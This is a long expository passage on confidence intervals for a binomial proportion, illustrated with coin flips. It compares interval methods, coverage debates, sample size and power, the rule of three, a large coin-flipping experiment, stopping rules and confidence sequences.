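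They recommended abandoning the Wald interval. For up to about 40 flips, they preferred the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys, a Bayesian interval with similar coverage. For larger samples they preferred Agresti–Coull because it performs about as well and is easier to explain. In a companion paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002), they showed that Agresti–Coull is on average the longest of the alternatives they compared, and that the others are shorter than Wald except when θ is near 0 or 1.

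### Recent comparisons

Kahouadji (2025) writes in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* that the Wald interval is still the standard one in most introductory textbooks. Kahouadji simulated 1,000 samples for every combination of a sample size from 1 to 100 and a θ from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. Coverage reached at least 95 per cent in 14 per cent of these 9,900 combinations for the Wald interval, 61 per cent for the Wilson interval, and 75 per cent for the interval that adds two heads and two tails. When Kahouadji extended the sample sizes to 1,000, the shares rose to 62, 80 and 84 per cent.

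The result for Wald agrees with the exact calculations, but the ranking of the other two procedures depends on how they are scored. A coverage of 94.9 per cent counts as a failure, just as 40 per cent does, although 1,000 simulations can measure coverage only to within about a percentage point. The score also ignores the width of the intervals, so a procedure that always reported "0 to 1" would get a perfect score.

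In *Confidence Intervals Based on the Modified Chi-Squared Distribution*, Wu, Xu and Kim (2025) proposed a new interval for small clinical studies. It also comes from a quadratic in θ, but with a correction that matters most near 0 and 1. In their simulations of 10,000 samples per setting, coverage with ten observations and θ = 0.1 was 64.7 per cent for Wald, 92.7 per cent for both Wilson and Agresti–Coull, and 98.7 per cent for the new interval. For seven heads in ten, their formula gives [0.387, 0.917], which is shorter than the Clopper–Pearson interval but lacks its guarantee of at least 95 per cent coverage. At θ = 0.75, the new interval contains θ only after 5 to 9 heads, which happens 92.4 per cent of the time.

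The problem also comes up when researchers measure how well AI systems sort texts into categories, because they often have few hand-labelled examples and success rates near 1. For a system that finds 88 per cent of 30 relevant texts, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives a Wald interval of [0.763, 0.996] and a Wilson interval of [0.719, 0.955]. In the paper's simulations, with samples of 10 to 250 texts, Wald was again among the least accurate methods, and Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson all did better.

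### Should 95 per cent be a minimum or an average?

Nobody in this literature defends the Wald interval for small samples. Statisticians disagree about whether the Wilson interval should be called a 95 per cent interval when its coverage is 98 per cent for some coins and 84 per cent for others.

By Neyman's definition, a method whose coverage falls below 95 per cent for some values of the parameter does not produce 95 per cent confidence intervals. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, point out that several widely recommended methods therefore do not strictly produce confidence intervals. George Casella wrote in a comment published with the paper by Brown and colleagues that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" In another comment, Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that if coverage cannot be exact, too much is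 better than too little.

Brown and colleagues replied that in modern statistics "95 per cent" usually means "approximately 95 per cent". Most models only approximate reality, and many methods rely on large-sample theory or simulation, so a strict minimum coverage can rarely be guaranteed. They thought it more sensible to get coverage as close to 95 per cent as possible than to insist that it never fall below that level. They called the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative".

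*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* shows that the Clopper–Pearson interval is on average longer than the Wilson interval by about 1/n, whatever the value of θ. With ten flips the difference is about 0.1, which is a lot when the whole interval is only 0.5 or 0.6 wide. With 100 flips of a fair coin, it is about 0.01 on a width of 0.2, and roughly ten more flips would make up for it. On the point about approximate models, the paper argues that the binomial is one of the few models that often describe the data accurately, so a coverage guarantee can be meaningful here.

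I would put the crux elsewhere, in what the average is an average of.

 

Averaging coverage over θ requires weights, and the usual choice weights every value from 0 to 1 equally. A statistician whose coins were spread evenly over that range would be right about 95 per cent of the time with the Wilson interval, but one who worked only with coins that almost always land heads could do much worse. Neyman's long-run argument does not depend on how the parameter values are distributed, so his exercise with 400 problems would have worked with any mixture of them. A guaranteed minimum coverage also holds for any mixture, whereas an average holds only for the weights used to calculate it. Kahouadji likewise objects that averages hide poor coverage near 0 and 1.

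Several statisticians have proposed compromises. Thulin (2012), in *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, keeps the Clopper–Pearson formula but lowers its confidence level until the coverage, averaged over the possible values of θ, is 95 per cent. For ten flips, with all values of θ weighted equally, that level is 87.2 per cent, and the interval for seven heads is about [0.412, 0.904]. The coverage can then fall below 95 per cent for some values of θ, but never below 87.2 per cent. Someone who expects θ to be near 0 or 1 can give those values more weight in the average.

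Garthwaite and colleagues average coverage over much shorter ranges. They require the average coverage of each one-sided limit between any two neighbouring jumps to reach the stated level, so good coverage for fair coins cannot make up for poor coverage for very biased ones. The Clopper–Pearson interval meets this requirement, but the Wilson interval does not. Their own method gives the shortest intervals, on average, of any equal-tailed method that meets it, which they proved for samples of up to 200.

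### Shorter intervals that keep the guarantee

The Clopper–Pearson interval allows an error of up to 2.5 per cent at each end, but the actual error is often smaller. Helge Blaker's interval, published in 2000, instead allows 5 per cent for both ends together. For each candidate θ, we take the probability of a result at least as far out as the observed one, in the same direction. We then add the largest tail probability from the opposite end that does not exceed the first, and drop the candidate if the total is 5 per cent or less.

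With θ = 0.35, the probability of seven or more heads is 2.6 per cent, just enough for Clopper–Pearson to keep 0.35 in its interval for seven heads. Blaker's method adds the probability of the largest tail at the opposite end that is no more probable than this. That tail is no heads, at 1.3 per cent, because the probability of one head or fewer is 8.6 per cent. The total is 3.9 per cent, which is below 5 per cent, so Blaker's method drops 0.35. Its interval for seven heads is about [0.381, 0.913], against [0.348, 0.933] for Clopper–Pearson, and its coverage is still at least 95 per cent for every coin. *An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference* (2021) derives the same interval by another route and also notes that it is never wider than Clopper–Pearson's.

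Corcoran and Mehta argued that intervals of this kind weaken the case against guaranteeing a minimum coverage. With 25 observations, the two exact methods they tested gave intervals at most 0.025 longer on average than the Jeffreys interval. Brown and colleagues replied that this difference could still be 8 or 10 per cent of the interval's length, which they did not consider negligible.

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* also lists some odd properties of the shorter exact intervals. Blaker's method sometimes gives two ranges of θ with a gap between them. The Blyth–Still–Casella interval, the shortest exact one, can give a 90 per cent interval that extends outside the 95 per cent interval for the same data. None of these methods removes the jumps in coverage. For a fair coin and ten flips, Blaker's coverage is 97.9 per cent, the same as Clopper–Pearson's.

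### Randomised and fuzzy intervals

Exact 95 per cent coverage is possible if the flipper adds randomness of her own. For θ = 0.5, the region from 3 to 7 heads has a probability below 0.95, and the region from 2 to 8 has a probability above 0.95. Suppose she always includes 3 to 7 and uses a separate random draw to include 2 and 8 with probability 0.676. The region's probability is then 0.891 + 0.676 × 0.088, which is 0.95.

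Agresti and Gottard (2005), in *Comment*, credit the original randomised interval for binomial data to Stevens (1950). To calculate it, the flipper draws a number v at random between 0 and 1. For seven heads, the two limits solve

P(8 or more heads) + v P(7 heads) = 0.025 for the lower limit, and

P(6 or fewer heads) + (1−v) P(7 heads) = 0.025 for the upper limit.

The interval is [0.348, 0.878] if v is 1 and [0.444, 0.933] if v is 0, and other draws give intervals in between. The extra draw fills the gaps between whole numbers of heads, so the probability of error is exactly 2.5 per cent at each end for every θ strictly between 0 and 1.

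The drawback is that two people who both saw seven heads can report different intervals just because they drew different values of v. The results can also be absurd. After ten heads, a draw of v below 0.025 rules out every value of θ, which leaves no interval.

Geyer and Meeden (2005), in *Fuzzy and Randomized Confidence Intervals and P-Values*, get exact coverage without the random draw. Their *fuzzy* interval gives each θ a degree of membership from 0 to 1, equal to the probability that a random draw would have included it. They start from a slightly different test, but the idea is easiest to see with Stevens's interval, for which Agresti and Gottard proposed a fuzzy version. For seven heads, every θ from 0.444 to 0.878 has full membership. Outside that range, membership falls to 0.70 at θ = 0.4 and 0.79 at θ = 0.9, and reaches 0 at 0.348 and 0.933. For any true θ, its average membership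 over repeated sets of ten flips is exactly 0.95.

Two people with the same data now get the same interval, but its edges are blurred, so that 0.4, for example, is in the interval only to degree 0.70. Agresti and Gottard favoured a simpler compromise, the mid-P interval, which amounts to fixing v at one half. For seven heads it is about [0.380, 0.917]. It has sharp limits and needs no random draw, but its coverage again jumps as θ changes and is below 95 per cent for some coins.

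## What ten flips can and cannot show about a coin

Seven heads in ten flips give a wide interval whichever procedure is used. The Clopper–Pearson interval, [0.348, 0.933], covers 0.585 of the range from 0 to 1. It contains both 0.5, a fair coin's probability of heads, and 0.9.

Five heads in ten flips give an even wider interval, [0.187, 0.813]. It includes both 0.2 and 0.8, and a coin with θ = 0.8 lands heads four times as often as one with θ = 0.2. An interval that includes 0.5 does not show that a coin is fair, because it may also include values far from 0.5.

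With five flips or fewer, no result can make the exact 95 per cent interval exclude 0.5. After five heads in five flips, the lower limit solves L^5 = 0.025, which gives 0.478. A fair coin produces five heads 3.1 per cent of the time, more than the 2.5 per cent allowed at that end. Six heads in six flips have a probability of 1.6 per cent if the coin is fair, and the lower limit rises to 0.541. The Wilson interval excludes 0.5 sooner, after four heads in four flips. But four flips of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight, so the Wilson interval's coverage in that case is only 87.5 per cent.

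### How often ten flips reveal a bias

With ten flips, the interval excludes 0.5 only after 0, 1, 9 or 10 heads. Statisticians call the probability of getting one of these results when the coin is biased the *power* of the test. If θ is 0.6, the power is 4.8 per cent, so the flipper would miss the bias about 19 times out of 20. If θ is 0.8, the power is 37.6 per cent, and she would still miss the bias more often than not.

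Low power makes a failure to find bias hard to interpret. The interval includes 0.5 in 97.9 per cent of sets of ten flips if the coin is fair and in 95.2 per cent if θ is 0.6. Someone told only that no bias was found in ten flips therefore learns almost nothing about which of these coins was flipped. The interval is more informative because it shows which biases the data exclude. For example, after 500 heads in 1,000 flips it is [0.469, 0.531], which excludes any bias of more than about three percentage points, although no number of flips could show that θ is exactly 0.5.

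Low power also distorts the results that exclude 0.5. Suppose many people each make ten flips of a coin with θ = 0.6, and only those whose intervals exclude 0.5 report their results. Nearly all of them will report a share of heads of 0.9 or 1, which greatly exaggerates the bias. About one in 29 will get no heads or one head and report a bias towards tails.

### How many flips are enough

For large samples, the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the share of heads. The standard error is largest when θ is 0.5, where it equals 0.5/√n, so the margin is at most about 0.98/√n. To get a margin of m, she needs

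n = (0.98/m)² = 0.96/m².

This gives about 96 flips for a margin of 0.1, 385 for 0.05 and 9,604 for 0.01. Halving the margin takes four times as many flips. The same formula gives an opinion poll of 1,000 people a margin of about three percentage points. The Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly wider than the formula suggests, so it needs a few more flips. A coin with θ near 0 or 1 needs fewer. If θ is 0.95, a margin of 0.01 takes about 1,825 flips.

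The Clopper–Pearson intervals for the same share of heads at three sample sizes show the law at work:

| Result | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.348 to 0.933 | 0.585 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.600 to 0.788 | 0.187 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.671 to 0.728 | 0.058 |

Each tenfold increase in flips narrows the confidence interval by a factor of about the square root of ten, or a little over three. A hundred flips with 70 per cent heads are enough to exclude a fair coin.

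If her aim is to detect a bias rather than to measure it, the number of flips depends on how large the bias is. The Wilson interval excludes 0.5 when the share of heads is more than 0.98/√n away from 0.5. Suppose θ is above 0.5 and she wants an 80 per cent chance of passing that threshold. In a normal distribution, 80 per cent of the results lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. So θ has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

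θ − 0.5 = 0.98/√n + 0.84 √(θ(1−θ)/n).

Solving for n gives

n = ((0.98 + 0.84 √(θ(1−θ))) / (θ − 0.5))².

| True θ | Chance that ten flips exclude 0.5 | Flips for an 80 per cent chance (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.508 | 2.2% | 30,700 |
| 0.55 | 2.8% | 783 |
| 0.6 | 4.8% | 194 |
| 0.7 | 14.9% | 47 |
| 0.8 | 37.6% | 20 |

The last column uses the Wilson interval. If θ is 0.6, the Clopper–Pearson interval has about a 76 per cent chance of excluding 0.5 after 194 flips, and about 199 flips are needed to reach 80 per cent. Halving the distance between θ and 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of flips needed.

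### Runs without a single head

When the coin never lands heads, the estimate of θ is 0 however many times she has flipped it, and only the upper limit depends on the number of flips. The one-sided upper limit U solves (1−U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking logarithms gives n ln(1−U) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small U, ln(1−U) is close to −U, so U is close to 3/n, which is the rule of three.

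| Flips, all tails | One-sided upper limit | 3/n | Upper limit of the central interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.3 | 0.308 |
| 30 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| 100 | 0.0295 | 0.03 | 0.0362 |
| 1,000 | 0.00299 | 0.003 | 0.00368 |

At ten flips the rule of three is too crude to be very useful, and ten tails in a row are still compatible with a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. If no heads appear, ten times as many flips make the upper limit on the chance of heads about ten times smaller, a faster fall than under the square-root law.

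Doctors meet this problem when a complication has not yet happened. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed surgeons who reported no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. They recommended 3/n as the maximum risk for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths could exclude only death rates above about 3 per cent, and a rate of 3 per cent would be alarming for a routine operation.

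Early trials of new treatments are often smaller still. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31 per cent of patients at a certain dose. Researchers want to know whether an additional treatment lowers that rate. If seven patients receive it and none loses hearing, the one-sided 90 per cent upper limit is 0.28, just below 0.31. At the 95 per cent level, they would need nine patients with no hearing loss to get a limit below 0.31.

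Carter and Woolson present such a trial as a way to pick treatments for further study, and they warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because no harm occurred in a small trial. The trial also has low power. If a treatment halved the rate of hearing loss, there would still be only a 31 per cent chance that none of the seven patients lost hearing, so most trials of a treatment this useful would fail the test.

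The opposite mistake is to treat the upper limit as an estimate of the risk. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance recommends the rule of three for assigning a frequency to some side effects first seen after a drug goes on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. If none of a trial's 600 patients had the side effect, the rule gives a frequency of 1 in 200, even if the true rate is one in a million.

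### An experiment with 350,757 flips

Few people have flipped coins often enough to detect a very small bias. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery used a model to predict one in 2007. Most people make a coin wobble when they flip it, and in the model a wobbling coin spends more time in the air with its starting side up. From high-speed recordings of real flips, they calculated that a coin should land on that side about 51 per cent of the time. Su explains in *Are Coins Fair?* that they used a model because telling 51 per cent from 50 by counting would take about 250,000 flips. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who later helped run such an experiment, gives the same figure in *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started*, on the Bayesian Spectacles blog.

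That figure implies a much stricter standard than an 80 per cent chance of detection. After 250,000 independent flips, the standard error is 0.001, so a bias of one percentage point is ten standard errors. By the formula above, about 19,600 flips would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

Bartoš and colleagues flipped coins more than enough times to meet either standard. Five students contributed at least 15,000 flips each for their bachelor's theses, 35 people came to flipping "marathons" of up to 12 hours, and the rest joined through an appeal on Twitter. They used 44 kinds of coin and filmed themselves flipping in sequences of about 100, with the starting side of the first flip in each sequence chosen at random.

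The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, a share of 0.5077. Bartoš and colleagues' main analysis is Bayesian, but they also calculated ordinary confidence intervals. Treating all the flips as independent, they got [0.5060, 0.5094], which excludes 0.5 and lies just below the predicted 0.51.

They counted 175,421 heads, a share of 0.5001, with an interval of [0.4985, 0.5018]. Like the interval for five heads in ten flips, this one includes 0.5, but the failure to find bias is informative here because the interval also excludes any average bias towards heads or tails of more than about 0.2 percentage points.

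A 0.508 probability of landing on the starting side is too close to 0.5 to notice in everyday use. The confidence interval from ten flips excludes 0.5 in 2.16 per cent of cases if the tendency exists and in 2.15 per cent if it does not. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that someone who knew the starting side and bet a dollar on each of 1,000 flips would gain 19 dollars on average. The standard deviation of the total is about 32 dollars, so luck would usually matter more than the tendency, and roughly one such gambler in four would lose money.

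### Many flips from few people

FlowingData's *coin flips might tend towards the same side they started* (2024) notes that all these flips came from only 48 people, which matters because the tendency varied from person to person. Thousands more flips by one person give a more precise estimate for that person but little evidence about anyone else.

When Bartoš and colleagues allowed for differences between people, the estimate became 0.5100 and the interval [0.5051, 0.5148]. It still excludes 0.5 but is nearly three times as wide as before. About 41,000 independent flips would have given the same precision. The researchers estimate the standard deviation between people at 0.0156, so the average of 48 people has a standard error of at least 0.0156/√48, or 0.0023, however often each person flips. By the same reasoning, a study needs at least 30 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting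 an average tendency of 0.508 in the general population, even if each one flips without limit.

Four flippers with shares above 0.53 also had a strong influence on the result. Leaving them out lowered the estimate to 0.5060, with an interval of [0.5032, 0.5088]. Someone who watched the videos thought that the flippers with the most extreme results had visibly poorer technique. In a model that lets the tendency change over time, the estimate for a person's first flips is 0.517, and the tendency might almost vanish after about 10,000 flips. The overall figure of 0.508 therefore partly reflects how long these volunteers kept going. Practice may explain the decline, but Bartoš and colleagues could not rule out tiredness or waning attention.

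Bartoš and colleagues considered another criticism legitimate, that the flippers knew the hypothesis and some of them might have influenced the results. An audit of 90 sequences found that people had made the flips they reported, and the share of same-side landings on the videos was close to the share in the records. But the videos were too poor to check each flip against the records, and the audit could not show whether anyone had deliberately flipped badly. Bartoš and colleagues thought manipulation unlikely and suggested that a future study should hide its aim from the flippers.

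An informal replication avoided some of these problems by asking 820 people to flip a coin ten times each. The coins landed on the side they started on 4,171 times out of 8,200, a share of 0.5087. This is very close to the main result, but the interval is about [0.498, 0.520], so the replication alone does not rule out 0.5.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

The width of a confidence interval reflects *sampling error*, the variation from one set of flips to the next when the model is correct. The width does not account for a wrong model or a biased way of flipping, and more flips do not help with either.

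Bartoš and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that shows how this can happen. Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku each flipped a coin 20,000 times. Larwood always started with heads up and got 10,231 heads. The interval for her chance of heads is [0.5046, 0.5185], so someone who did not know how she held the coin might conclude that it was biased. Ku always started with tails up and got 10,014 tails, and the interval for her chance of tails easily includes 0.5.

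Suppose a fair coin lands on its starting side with probability 0.508 and the flipper always starts with heads up. Her intervals are valid for the chance of heads when she flips this way, which is 0.508. If she treats them as intervals for the chance of heads under fair flipping, which is 0.5, they become less reliable as she collects more data. They include 0.5 about 98 per cent of the time with ten flips, 20 per cent of the time with 30,700 flips, and almost never with 350,757.

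The problem would appear much sooner with the most biased of the 48 flippers, whose coins landed on the side they started on 60.1 per cent of the time. If that person always started with heads up, an ordinary coin would give seven or more heads in ten about 38 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent under fair flipping. Seven heads in ten might then be due to the person's flipping rather than a bias in the coin.

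Dependence between flips causes a different error by making the true standard error larger than the binomial formula gives. If the same person started each flip with the coin as it had just landed, a nominal 95 per cent interval from a long series would include θ only about 89 per cent of the time. More flips would narrow the interval without improving its coverage.

The flipper can prevent both errors by choosing the starting side of each flip at random, for example by rolling a die. A tendency to land on the starting side then favours heads as often as tails, and the result of one flip no longer affects the next.

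## How the rule for stopping the flips changes the interval

The interval [0.348, 0.933] assumes that the flipper decided in advance to flip ten times. Suppose she had instead decided to flip until her third tail, and it came on the tenth flip. She would have the same seven heads and three tails, but her 95 per cent interval would be [0.400, 0.933]. Statisticians call the plan for when to stop collecting data the *stopping rule*.

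### Flipping until the third tail

Under this plan the number of tails is always three, and the number of flips, N, varies. For N to equal 10, the tenth flip must be a tail and the first nine must contain exactly two tails. Those two tails can fall in C(9,2) = 36 ways, so

P(N = 10) = 36 θ^7 (1−θ)^3.

N can be 3, 4, 5 and so on without limit, and coins with a high θ tend to need more flips. As before, we allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. The lower limit is the θ for which the third tail takes ten or more flips with probability 0.025. That happens exactly when the first nine flips contain at most two tails, or in other words at least seven heads. So L solves

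36 L^7 (1−L)^2 + 9 L^8 (1−L) + L^9 = 0.025,

which gives L = 0.400.

The upper limit U is the θ for which the third tail arrives within ten flips with probability 0.025. The third tail arrives within ten flips exactly when those flips contain at least three tails, or at most seven heads. The equation for U is therefore the same as for ten fixed flips, and U is again 0.933.

The p-values differ too. Here we count only results that point towards heads. If we planned to flip ten times, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives seven or more heads, which is 176/1024, or 0.172. If we planned to stop at the third tail, it is the probability that a fair coin takes ten or more flips to produce that tail, which is 46/512, or 0.090.

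She might also have planned to stop at her seventh head. If that head came on the tenth flip, the lower limit would be the same as for a fixed number of ten flips, and the upper limit would be slightly lower.

| Plan | 95 per cent interval | One-sided p-value against a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten flips | 0.348 to 0.933 | 0.172 |
| Until the third tail | 0.400 to 0.933 | 0.090 |
| Until the seventh head | 0.348 to 0.925 | 0.172 |

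### Sequences that could not have happened

If she always makes ten flips, she could get any of the 120 sequences of seven heads and three tails. If she stops at the third tail, she could get only the 36 that end with a tail. In the other 84, the third tail comes earlier, so she would have stopped before the tenth flip.

For a fair coin, those 84 sequences have a total probability of 84/1024, or 0.082, which is the whole difference between the two p-values. The more extreme results contribute equally to both, because the third tail takes eleven or more flips exactly when the first ten flips include at least eight heads. The probability of that is 0.055 under either plan.

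Coverage also depends on the plan for when to stop, because the plan determines which results are possible. The flipper's interval therefore depends partly on sequences of flips she never saw.

The stopping rule can determine whether a result counts as significant. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give the standard example of three successes in twelve trials. The one-sided p-value against a success rate of one half is 0.073 if the researchers fixed the number of trials, and 0.033 if they stopped at the third success. At the 5 per cent level, they would reject the hypothesis only under the second plan.

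### The likelihood principle

Many statisticians find this dependence on the plan absurd. In *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)*, Lindley and Phillips (1976) argued from the likelihoods that the plan should make no difference. The likelihood is 120 θ^7 (1−θ)^3 if we plan ten flips and 36 θ^7 (1−θ)^3 if we plan to flip until the third tail. The constants 120 and 36 do not involve θ, so they cancel whenever we compare two values of θ. Under either plan, the data are 2.3 times as probable when θ is 0.7 as when θ is 0.5.

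The *likelihood principle* is the claim that all the information the observed data provide about θ is in the likelihood function, and that proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions. Bayesian inference satisfies it automatically, because the data enter Bayes' theorem only through the likelihood. Confidence intervals and p-values generally violate it. The principle lets us ignore the stopping rule only if, as Sosa and colleagues note, the rule does not depend on the unknown parameter, as it might if a friend who knew θ told the person flipping the coin when to stop.

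Another argument concerns the experimenter's intentions. In the 1940s, the British statistician George Barnard suggested that the stopping rule was irrelevant, because people judging an experiment cannot know what plan the experimenter had in mind. If the flipper wrote down her ten results but forgot which plan she had followed, she could not be sure which Clopper–Pearson interval to calculate, even though her notes would be missing nothing about the coin or the flips.

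In 1962, Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two other principles that many frequentists accept. The first is that inference should use only the part of the data that bears on the parameter. The second is that when chance chose between several experiments, inference should depend only on the one that was performed. Anyone who accepts both but rejects the likelihood principle has to find a fault in the derivation, and some statisticians believe they have found one.

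### The frequentist reply

At a London seminar in 1959, published as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the American statistician Leonard Savage argued that the stopping rule is irrelevant. He had thought the idea a scandal when he first heard it from Barnard in 1952, but could now "scarcely believe that some people resist an idea so patently right". The medical statistician Peter Armitage disagreed, saying that if a man deliberately stopped when his data had strayed far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

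Fixed-n intervals still have at least 95 per cent coverage if the flipping stops at the third tail. The fixed-n interval [0.348, 0.933] contains [0.400, 0.933], the interval calculated for that stopping rule, and the same holds however many flips the third tail takes. Coverage can fall below 95 per cent if someone keeps flipping until the interval supports a particular conclusion.

Suppose the flipper has a fair coin, calculates the fixed-n interval after every flip, and stops as soon as it excludes 0.5. The earliest she can stop is after the sixth flip, if she gets six heads or six tails in a row, which has a probability of 3.1 per cent. Her next chance comes at the ninth flip, when eight heads or eight tails are enough, and this adds 2.3 percentage points. The tenth flip adds nothing. Over ten flips, she therefore has a 5.5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the coin is biased,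 compared with 2.1 per cent if she calculates the interval only once, after the tenth flip.

Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe published such calculations in 1969. The table gives their error rates for running a nominal 5 per cent test after every observation, as Ludbrook reports them in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003).

| Observations so far | Coin flips | Normally distributed measurements |
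|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

The rates are lower for coin flips because a single exact test usually has an error rate well below 5 per cent. They still climb steadily as the flips continue. In a simulation of the same procedure in *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014), the rate reached 26 per cent by 150 flips. If the flipper gives up after 100 flips, about 77 per cent of her intervals for a fair coin contain the true value.

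If someone keeps flipping until her interval excludes θ, and never gives up, the chance that her final interval contains θ is zero. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the share of heads will at some point stray from θ by more than any fixed number of standard errors, so she is certain to stop eventually. But Kager and Meester (2024), in *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values*, note that the expected number of flips is infinite, even for a deviation of one standard error, if we ignore lucky runs at the start.

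A researcher can run into the same problem without meaning to cheat. In *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, Pace and Salvan (2020) simulated 10,000 long series of fair flips and calculated an approximate 95 per cent interval at every sample size from 100 to 4,000. In 42 per cent of the series, at least one interval missed 0.5. In 12 per cent, two intervals from the same series did not overlap, so a researcher who published both would have contradicted herself.

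### Does the likelihood mislead as well?

Savage replied that someone who judges data by likelihood ratios is hard to fool. His example used balls in an urn, but a coin whose θ is either 0.75 or 0.25 works equally well. Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of 0.75 by three, and each tail divides it by three. Someone who wants to flip until the ratio exceeds 10 needs heads to lead tails by three. If θ is 0.25, the probability that this ever happens is (1/3)^3, or 1/27, however many times she flips.

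The probability that the ratio ever reaches k in favour of a false hypothesis is at most 1/k. This bound applies to a comparison with one alternative, or with a set of alternatives whose weights were chosen beforehand. Kager and Meester compared the hypothesis that a coin is fair with the hypothesis that every value of θ is equally probable. If someone flips a fair coin at least 400 times and then continues until the number of heads is five standard deviations from its mean, the ratio against fairness at that moment is on average about 0.26, by their approximation. The data therefore typically favour the fair coin, even though the p-value is below one in a million.

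The protection disappears if she picks the alternative after seeing the data. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) reports a simulation that flipped a fair coin up to 500 times, checked after every flip, and rejected fairness as soon as a likelihood ratio against it reached 20. The error rate was 4.2 per cent when the alternative was fixed in advance, but 22.5 per cent when the ratio used the maximum likelihood estimate computed from the flips.

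By 1959 Barnard himself had moved to a middle position. He still thought the stopping rule was irrelevant for choosing among specified hypotheses, but he thought it mattered for checking whether data agree with a single hypothesis when nobody has yet specified an alternative. If someone tested for extrasensory perception until reaching a significance level of one in ten thousand, Barnard would consider how long that took. David Cox similarly objected that the stopping rule drops out of the Bayesian argument because that argument addresses a somewhat different question.

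I think Armitage is right to object to reporting the fixed-n interval for every stopping rule. Its 95 per cent is a claim about repeated use, and that claim becomes false when the number of flips is not fixed in advance. The objection does not show that the likelihood has changed. The remaining disagreement is about whether an interval needs a guaranteed error rate at all.

### Intervals that hold whenever she stops

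Frequentists can also get a guarantee that survives any stopping rule, by asking for more from the start. An ordinary confidence procedure has 95 per cent coverage at each sample size taken separately. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval C_n after every flip, with

P(θ is in C_n for every n = 1, 2, 3, …) ≥ 0.95, whatever the value of θ.

If all the intervals contain θ, so does the one where she stops. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) notes that, conversely, a method of computing intervals that has 95 per cent coverage under every possible stopping rule is a confidence sequence. The idea goes back to Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling in the 1960s. Robbins (1970), in *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*, gave the general method, which Pace and Salvan later explained for a wider audience.

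For the coin, we compare each candidate θ with an average over all the candidates. If we average the probability of a particular sequence, θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k), over all values of θ from 0 to 1, with equal weights, we get

1 / ((n+1) C(n,k)).

The rule drops a candidate when this average is at least 20 times the probability that the candidate gives to the sequence. It therefore keeps every θ for which

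(n+1) C(n,k) θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k) > 0.05.

To see why this works, we can list every sequence of flips that ends when the rule first drops the true θ. The true probability of each sequence is at most 1/20 of its average probability. None of these sequences is the beginning of another, so at most one can occur, and their average probabilities add up to at most 1. Their true probabilities therefore add up to at most 1/20, and this sum is the probability that the rule ever drops the true θ, however long she flips.

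For seven heads in ten flips, the condition is 1,320 θ^7 (1−θ)^3 > 0.05, which gives the interval [0.267, 0.963] whether she planned ten flips, waited for the third tail or stopped when the phone rang. Pace and Salvan point out that such intervals comply with the likelihood principle, because they depend on the data only through the likelihood, and still have a frequentist guarantee.

### The price in width

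The interval is 0.697 wide, about a fifth wider than the fixed-n interval, and the gap grows with the number of flips.

| Result | Fixed-n interval | Width | Confidence sequence | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.348 to 0.933 | 0.585 | 0.267 to 0.963 | 0.697 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.600 to 0.788 | 0.187 | 0.543 to 0.831 | 0.288 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.671 to 0.728 | 0.058 | 0.647 to 0.750 | 0.103 |

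With 70 per cent heads, the confidence sequence needs about 270 flips to become as narrow as the fixed-n interval is after 100. It extends about 3.2 standard errors to either side at 100 flips and 3.6 at 1,000, and the multiple keeps rising slowly. Some rise is unavoidable, because the share of heads will eventually differ from the true probability by more than any fixed number of standard errors. The sequence also takes eight heads in a row to exclude a fair coin, while the fixed-n interval takes six.

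Any weights that are positive everywhere and fixed in advance give the same guarantee as the equal weights. The intervals are narrower if the weights are concentrated near the true θ and wider if they are concentrated far from it, but coverage is at least 95 per cent either way.

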